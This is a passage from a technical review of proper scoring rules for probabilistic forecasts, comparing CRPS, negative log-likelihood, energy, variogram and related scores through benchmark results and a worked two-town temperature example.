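ScoringBench includes versions of the CRPS that give different weights to different quantile levels. In the version that emphasises low outcomes, the weight at level α is (1 − α)², so a loss at the 5% quantile counts 361 times as much as an equal loss at the 95% quantile. Other versions emphasise high outcomes or the centre. According to Landsgesell and colleagues, rankings agree most closely between scores from the same family. A model's rank is therefore more likely to change between the CRPS and a density-based score than between two weighted versions of the CRPS.

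Plain negative log-likelihood is not among the benchmark's scores. The nearest is a *density power divergence* score, which for a forecast density f and an outcome y is

$$\int f(t)^{1+\beta}\,dt - \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right) f(y)^{\beta}$$

As β approaches zero, this score becomes the log score plus a constant. ScoringBench uses values as low as 0.01, where the two scores are close for most outcomes. For a given forecast, an outcome with a density of one in a million scores 13.0 worse than an outcome with a density of 1, compared with 13.8 under the log score. But an outcome with zero density scores only 101 worse, whereas its log score is infinite. The finite penalty makes the score practical for histograms with empty bins, but a poor test of how an unlimited penalty affects a ranking.

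ScoringBench is therefore good evidence that rankings depend on the score. It is not evidence that negative log-likelihood ranks models badly.

### The same models under log-likelihood and the CRPS

A more direct comparison comes from Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*. They compared two versions of TabPFN and a version of TabICL that outputs quantiles with about 20 other methods, on 39 datasets and with training sets of 50 to 20,000 rows. They ranked all the models by log-likelihood, by the CRPS and by a density-based loss:

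$$\int f(t)^2\,dt - 2f(y)$$

This loss is the density power divergence with β = 1. It is proper and, like the log score, rewards density at the outcome, but its penalty for an unlikely outcome is limited. For the earlier overconfident temperature forecast, with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the loss is −1.03 if the reading is 15 °C and 0.56 if it is 18 °C. It would still be 0.56 at 30 °C, whereas the log score is already 18.2 at 18 °C.

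The three scores mostly agreed, and the pretrained models were best on the large majority of datasets under each. In a separate test of estimating galaxy distances, TabPFN trained on 50,000 examples beat every rival trained on 500,000 under all three scores.

TabICL was the exception. The table shows its average rank among all the methods.

| Training rows | Density-based loss | Log-likelihood | CRPS |
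|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 20,000 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

With 20,000 rows, TabICL had the best average rank under the CRPS. Under log-likelihood, it ranked behind both versions of TabPFN and a neural network called Flow-Spline, whose average rank was 3.9. Only 16 datasets were large enough for this test, but the pattern was the same with 1,000 rows on all 39 datasets.

Izbicki and Rodrigues think the conversion is the likely cause. TabICL supplied 199 quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%. To get a density, they interpolated between the quantiles and calculated the slope of the resulting CDF, which magnifies any unevenness in the quantiles' spacing. The CRPS can use the quantiles directly. If this explanation is right, the log score penalised TabICL partly for a step the model did not perform.

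Training may also explain why the models' ranks differ between scores. TabICL learns by minimising quantile losses, which approximate the CRPS, while TabPFN learns by minimising the log score of its histogram bins. Each model does relatively better on the score it was trained on, as one would expect even if the conversion were perfect. Izbicki and Rodrigues did not separate the two causes. Trying several conversions on the same quantiles would help separate them, because a large change in TabICL's log-likelihood rank would point to the conversion.

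Datasets with few distinct outcomes caused a different problem. On one dataset whose outcomes are digits and another of retail purchases, a network that predicts bins beat TabPFN on the density-based loss because it concentrated probability on the values that occur. The advantage disappeared on the digits dataset once there were 500 training rows, but persisted on the purchases dataset at 20,000. Knowing which values can occur is useful, but a density-based loss can reward it too much. In the earlier example of ten equally likely integers, a forecast that puts its probability in strips of width w has a loss of −0.1/w. Narrowing the strips from 1 to 0.01 improves the loss from −0.1 to −10, although the forecast says nothing more about which integer will come up. A score can therefore reward narrow spikes even if it limits the penalty for unexpected outcomes.

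Models that ranked well on all three proper scores were not always well calibrated. With 5,000 or more training rows, the two TabPFN versions ranked only seventh to ninth on average for how evenly their F(y) values were spread, while a network that outputs a mixture of normal distributions was usually the best calibrated. A model with slightly worse calibration can still score well if its forecasts are sharper.

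In a 2023 study, Dheur and Ben Taieb looked more closely at the calibration of neural networks for regression, some trained on negative log-likelihood and others on the CRPS. They used the same collections of datasets that ScoringBench draws on. Adjusting the forecasts after training gave the best calibration, while adding a calibration penalty during training gave a good balance between calibration and sharpness. That balance matters because an adjustment aimed at coverage can make the whole distribution worse, as the poor results of ScoringBench's conformal wrapper show.

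### When one score worsens and the other barely moves

The same change in a model can also affect one score more than the other. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) trained a network for 62 more passes through the data after its negative log-likelihood on held-out cases had reached its best value. The negative log-likelihood worsened by 0.046, or 1.53%, while the CRPS worsened by only 0.18%. Two more runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern.

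These percentages don't show that negative log-likelihood is over eight times as sensitive to overfitting as the CRPS. As the paper points out, negative log-likelihood has no natural zero, so a percentage change in it means little. The two figures also measure different things, since negative log-likelihood evaluated the joint density of the network's four outputs and the CRPS evaluated each output separately.

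The absolute change is easier to interpret. A rise of 0.046 means that the network typically assigned about 4.5% less density to the outcomes than before. The paper concludes that a flat CRPS doesn't rule out overfitting and recommends that developers also watch the likelihood or a calibration test. It cites a similar case from particle physics, in which Baattrup and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal CRPS and found that their intervals differed in coverage.

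### Chemistry and materials science

Chemists often need uncertainty estimates to decide which molecule or material to test next. In 2020, Hirschfeld and colleagues compared several methods for producing these estimates on five datasets of molecular properties. They evaluated the methods by negative log-likelihood, measures of calibration, and how well the stated uncertainties ranked the errors, and found that no method was clearly better than all the others.

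In the same year, Tran, Neiswanger and colleagues proposed judging models of material properties by their accuracy, calibration and sharpness. They tested the approach on predictions of the energy with which molecules stick to the surface of a catalyst. The best model combined a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a normal distribution for each prediction. Reporting the three qualities separately makes it easier to see why a model does well, but readers must still decide how much calibration to give up for sharper forecasts. A proper score sets this trade-off automatically, in a way that depends on which score is used.

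Rasmussen and colleagues compared the evaluation measures themselves in 2023. For one popular measure, the rank correlation between stated uncertainties and actual errors, they got values of 0.05 and 0.65 from the same simple model just by changing the test set. If all the molecules in a test set are about equally hard to predict, which errors are largest depends on chance, and even perfect uncertainties will barely correlate with them.

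They also argued that a negative log-likelihood means little on its own, and suggested comparing it with a reference value. To get the reference, one simulates errors from the model's own stated uncertainties and calculates the score that the model would receive if those uncertainties were right. For normal forecasts, the gap between the actual score and the reference is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\overline{z^2} - 1\right)$$

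where z is the error divided by the stated standard deviation and the bar denotes an average over cases. The overconfident temperature forecast has a reference of 0.73 and an actual score of 18.2, so the gap of 17.5 exposes it at once. But a climatological forecast with the right overall variance has a gap of zero, however vague it is. The gap is therefore a check on the stated spread, and ranking the models still requires the score itself.

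### Rankings of forecasts about world events

In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (2013), Merkle and Steyvers rescored forecasts of world events with a family of strictly proper scores, and their conclusions varied greatly. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the study's Brier and log score rankings. These were not regression forecasts, but Merkle and Steyvers also noted that researchers who find the choice of proper score makes little difference have usually tried only a few popular ones.

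The scores in this family differ in the weight they give to each decision threshold c, which is proportional to

$$c^{\,a-1}(1-c)^{\,b-1}$$

Setting a = b = 1 gives the Brier score, and a = b = 0 gives the log score. Unequal values of a and b suit users for whom a missed event is worse than a false alarm, or the reverse.

The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does, so a single one can reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster assigns a probability of 95% to the actual outcome on 19 of 20 questions and 0.1% on the other, while a second assigns it 75% on all 20. The first has the better average Brier score (0.052 compared with 0.063) but the worse average log score (0.39 compared with 0.29). If many forecasters occasionally make such errors, the log score ranks them largely by their few worst answers, while the Brier score ranks them largely by their usual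 ones.

The figure of 0.15 shouldn't be read as an estimate of how well the CRPS and negative log-likelihood agree in regression. These forecasters gave probabilities to a short list of possible answers instead of constructing a density, and the Brier score evaluated only those probabilities. In regression, the CRPS also covers many thresholds at which all reasonable forecasts agree. How often it disagrees with negative log-likelihood also depends on which models are compared. A benchmark will produce many unimportant reversals if its models are nearly identical, but few if they vary widely in quality.

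## Does the preference for the CRPS hold when several quantities are forecast together?

The case for the CRPS is weaker when a forecast covers several quantities. Averaging the CRPS over the quantities ignores how they vary together. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities, is strictly proper but often changes little when the forecast gets their correlations wrong. Negative log-likelihood is much more sensitive to these errors if it uses the joint density, but many forecasts don't have a reliable joint density.

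### Two towns with the same weather

Suppose the noon temperatures in two neighbouring towns each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. Their correlation is 0.9, so the towns are usually warm or cool on the same days. Forecast A is exactly right. Forecast B gives each town the right distribution but treats the two as independent. An electricity company might want to know the chance that both towns will be above 18 °C, which is 11.5% according to A and 2.5% according to B.

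A and B have the same CDF for each town, so they get the same CRPS for each town whatever the temperatures turn out to be. The averaged CRPS is therefore proper but not strictly proper for joint forecasts. Averaging a separate log score for each town would have the same flaw. A score can distinguish A from B only if it evaluates the two temperatures jointly.

The *energy score* does this by replacing the distances in the CRPS with straight-line distances between points:

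$$\text{ES}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert$$

Here y is the list of outcomes, and X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast. For a single quantity, the energy score equals the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean and can be computed directly from ensembles, though quantities in different units need a common scale first.

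The *variogram score*, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, compares the differences between pairs of quantities:

$$\text{VS}_p(F, y) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left(|y_i - y_j|^p - \mathbb{E}|X_i - X_j|^p\right)^2$$

The evaluator chooses the power p, usually 0.5, 1 or 2, and the weights w, which can give more importance to pairs of places that are close together. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because making a forecast 10 °C too warm in both towns doesn't change the differences between them and so doesn't change the score.

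The table shows the expected scores of the two forecasts.

| Score | Forecast A (correlation 0.9) | Forecast B (correlation 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS of the two towns | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Energy score | 2.48 | 2.59 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Joint log score | 4.20 | 5.04 |

B's energy score is only 4% worse than A's. A forecast with the right correlation that was 0.9 °C too warm in both towns would get about the same energy score as B. But the joint log score penalizes B's missing correlation about 17 times as much as the 0.9 °C error.

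### How well do the scores detect a wrong correlation?

Pinson and Tastu (2013) studied this weakness using normal distributions in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*. With two quantities, the expected energy score rises by at most 7.4%, which happens when a forecaster assumes independence but the correlation is perfect. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecaster states 0.4, the score rises by less than 2%. This maximum grows with the number of quantities but stays below 15%. The score also rises faster when forecasters overstate a correlation than when they understate it, so those who are unsure have little reason to stop assuming independence.

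However, a small percentage change can be easy to detect if it is large compared with the random variation in the scores. This may help explain why researchers disagree about the energy score. Ziel and Berk concluded in 2019 that it did best in their simulations of normal distributions with different correlations, ahead of the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores.

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* that percentages can be misleading. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity indexes, with eight series in each dataset. They then treated each model in turn as the true one, generated 5,000 outcomes from it for each date, and scored all eight models against those outcomes. Under the variogram score with p = 2, the models' average score was 78 times the true model's,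 compared with 2.8 times for p = 0.5 and 1.2 times for the energy score. But a few extremely large values inflated the figure for p = 2.

Alexander and colleagues also counted how often a wrong model beat the true one on a single outcome. When the true model had changing correlations, this happened about half the time under the variogram score with p = 2, 31–32% of the time with p = 0.5, and roughly 40% of the time under the energy score. They therefore favour p = 0.5. They did not test the log score. Their models also differed in the distributions of the separate series as well as in the correlations, so the results do not show how well each score detects errors in correlation alone.

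Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic comparison, and the only one of the three to include the log score, in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They introduced 19 types of error into forecasts of 16 to 4,096 quantities, and set the size of each error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For example, when the error was to leave every correlation out of the forecast, the true correlations were 0.21 with 16 quantities and 0.001 with 4,096. The table shows how often other scores detected four of the errors, with the best sample size for each score, averaged over the number of quantities.

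| Error in the forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean is wrong | 84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Every correlation is missing | 9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlations within pairs are missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| One peak instead of two | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The averaged CRPS detected wrong means as well as the log score did, but it detected missing correlations at close to the 5% rate expected by chance. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes, instead of 30, to match the log score on missing correlations.

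The test favoured the log score, which was calculated from the exact density while the other scores were calculated from samples. One of the two forecasts was also always the true distribution, which favours the log score under the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The Dawid–Sebastiani score had an advantage too, because it is nearly the log score of a normal distribution and the data in the correlation tests were normal. However, it can't be calculated unless there are more samples than quantities.

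In a more realistic test, Marcotte and colleagues imagined a company that decides a day ahead which solar plants to shut for maintenance and how much electricity to promise. They fitted a model to real solar data, treated it as the truth, and introduced three errors that would reduce the company's profit. The table shows how often each score detected them from 30 outcomes and 100 forecast samples.

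| Error in the forecast | Lost profit | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The log score detected all three errors every time. These errors were easier to detect than those in the main benchmark. The energy score easily detected the missing correlations but was much worse at detecting forecasts that were all slightly too high. The CRPS and the variogram score each detected an error that the other missed.

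Marcotte and colleagues warn that research papers often use too little data for any of these scores to be reliable. For example, a popular electricity benchmark involves forecasting 8,880 quantities together but usually has only seven test periods, although the dataset covers 5,790 points in time. They recommend using many more test periods and forecast samples.

### Scoring only the total

Many papers on time series use *CRPS-sum*, the CRPS of the sum of all the quantities. It does depend on correlation, because the sum varies more when the quantities move together. In the two-town example, its expected value is 3.30 °C for forecast A and 3.37 °C for forecast B, a difference of only 2%.

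A more serious problem is that errors can cancel. If a forecast is 10 °C too warm in one town and 10 °C too cold in the other, but otherwise correct, the total still has the right distribution and the forecast gets the best possible expected score. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) found this problem on a real dataset, where a dummy model whose forecasts looked like random noise got a better CRPS-sum than a state-of-the-art method. The CRPS-sum makes sense for a user who needs only the total, such as a grid operator planning for overall demand, but it can't show whether the separate forecasts are good.

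### The case for joint negative log-likelihood

The joint log score includes dependence automatically. For two quantities, it splits into two parts:

$$-\log f(y_1, y_2) = -\log f(y_1) - \log f(y_2 \mid y_1)$$

The second part is the log score for the second town, given the temperature in the first. If the first town is warm, the expected temperature in the second rises under forecast A but not under B. This makes B's score worse by 0.83 on average, which is the whole difference between their joint log scores. The joint log score is strictly proper for forecasts with a joint density, and it doesn't require choosing which pairs or features to compare.

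The main drawback of the log score is that it needs the forecast's joint density. Estimating a density from an ensemble is difficult for a single quantity and soon becomes impractical for many. With eight quantities and ten bins for each, a histogram would have 100 million cells. Roordink and Hess left the log score out of their evaluation because several of their models had no explicit density, and the results depended considerably on how they estimated one.

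The other difficulty arises when a forecast allows some combination of the quantities almost no variation, so that its covariance matrix is nearly singular. Suppose a third forecaster gives both towns the right distribution but a correlation of 0.999, which implies a standard deviation of only 0.13 °C for the difference between the towns. If the readings are 15.5 and 14.5 °C, both are close to the forecast mean, but the joint log score is 28.7, compared with 3.5 for forecast A and 4.1 for forecast B. The penalty is deserved if the third forecaster believed the towns would be almost identical. But a covariance matrix estimated from limited data can easily imply such certainty by accident, and the number of correlations to estimate grows from one for two quantities to 4,950 for 100.

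An exact relationship between quantities causes the opposite problem. Suppose a forecast covers demand in two regions and their total. As with rounded data, the forecaster can lower the log score without limit, here by concentrating the density around values that add up correctly. Leaving the total out of the joint score avoids this problem.

### Extending the CRPS in other ways

Several newer scores try to combine the robustness of the CRPS with the log score's sensitivity to dependence. Roordink and Hess's *Conditional CRPS* follows the same steps as the formula for the joint log score:

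1. Calculate the CRPS of the forecast for the first quantity.
2. Update the forecast for the second quantity using the observed value of the first, and calculate the CRPS of the updated forecast.
3. Continue in the same way, each time using all the values observed so far, and add up the results.

If the first town reaches 18 °C, forecast A's updated distribution for the second town has a mean of 17.7 °C and a standard deviation of 1.3 °C, while B's still has a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The expected Conditional CRPS is 2.43 °C for A and 3.39 °C for B, a much larger difference than under the energy score.

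The full sequence gives a strictly proper score for distributions with a finite mean that are either discrete or have a joint density, but not for every mixture of the two. The score can depend on the order of the quantities. It also requires a forecast that can be updated, so a small ensemble isn't enough. To avoid unstable calculations with large matrices, Roordink and Hess trained their networks on a simpler version that updates the forecast of each quantity using at most one other.

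They compared these networks with equivalents trained by maximum likelihood on seven real datasets, using the energy score and three variogram scores. Networks that produced a single normal distribution did better with Conditional CRPS training in 23 of 28 comparisons, and those that produced mixtures did better in 18 of 28. But the likelihood training also used only two quantities at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how Conditional CRPS compares with the full joint likelihood.

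Zheng and Sun designed MVG-CRPS for multivariate normal forecasts. It subtracts the forecast means from the outcomes, then rotates the result onto axes along which the forecast has no correlation. For the two towns, forecast A's axes correspond to their average temperature and the difference between them. The score is the sum of the CRPS along these axes. It has an exact formula, so training needs no random samples. On one electricity dataset, training took 23 minutes with MVG-CRPS, 67 with the log score and 782 with the energy score.

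Models trained on MVG-CRPS beat those trained on the log score on 12 of 13 datasets with one type of network and 11 of 13 with another. But the main measure in these comparisons was CRPS-sum, which can hide errors in the separate series. Zheng and Sun prove only that MVG-CRPS is strictly proper among normal distributions. The score is also ambiguous when a forecast has the same spread along two axes, because the directions of those axes are then arbitrary. Forecast B's expected score is 3.20 or 3.39 °C depending on which axes the software uses, although both are worse than A's 2.87 °C.

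*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) suggests building scores around the features that matter to the user. The evaluator chooses a feature, such as the total rainfall in a river basin or the highest temperature in a region, and calculates it for the outcome and for each member of the ensemble. The evaluator then compares the ensemble's values with the outcome's, using a proper score for a single quantity. This can be repeated for other features and the scores added up, with weights if some features matter more. The total is always proper, because a forecaster who states the true joint distribution also states the true distribution of every feature. CRPS-sum and the variogram score are examples of this approach.

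For the two towns, one could add the CRPS of the temperature difference to the CRPS of each town. The expected CRPS of the difference is 0.76 °C for forecast A and 1.16 °C for forecast B, so this score reveals the missing correlation. It can be computed from an ensemble alone. The combined score isn't strictly proper for all joint distributions, because different joint distributions can agree on all the chosen features. Pic and colleagues accept this limitation because scores for separate features show what a forecast gets wrong, which a single strictly proper score does not. They recommend using several such scores together.
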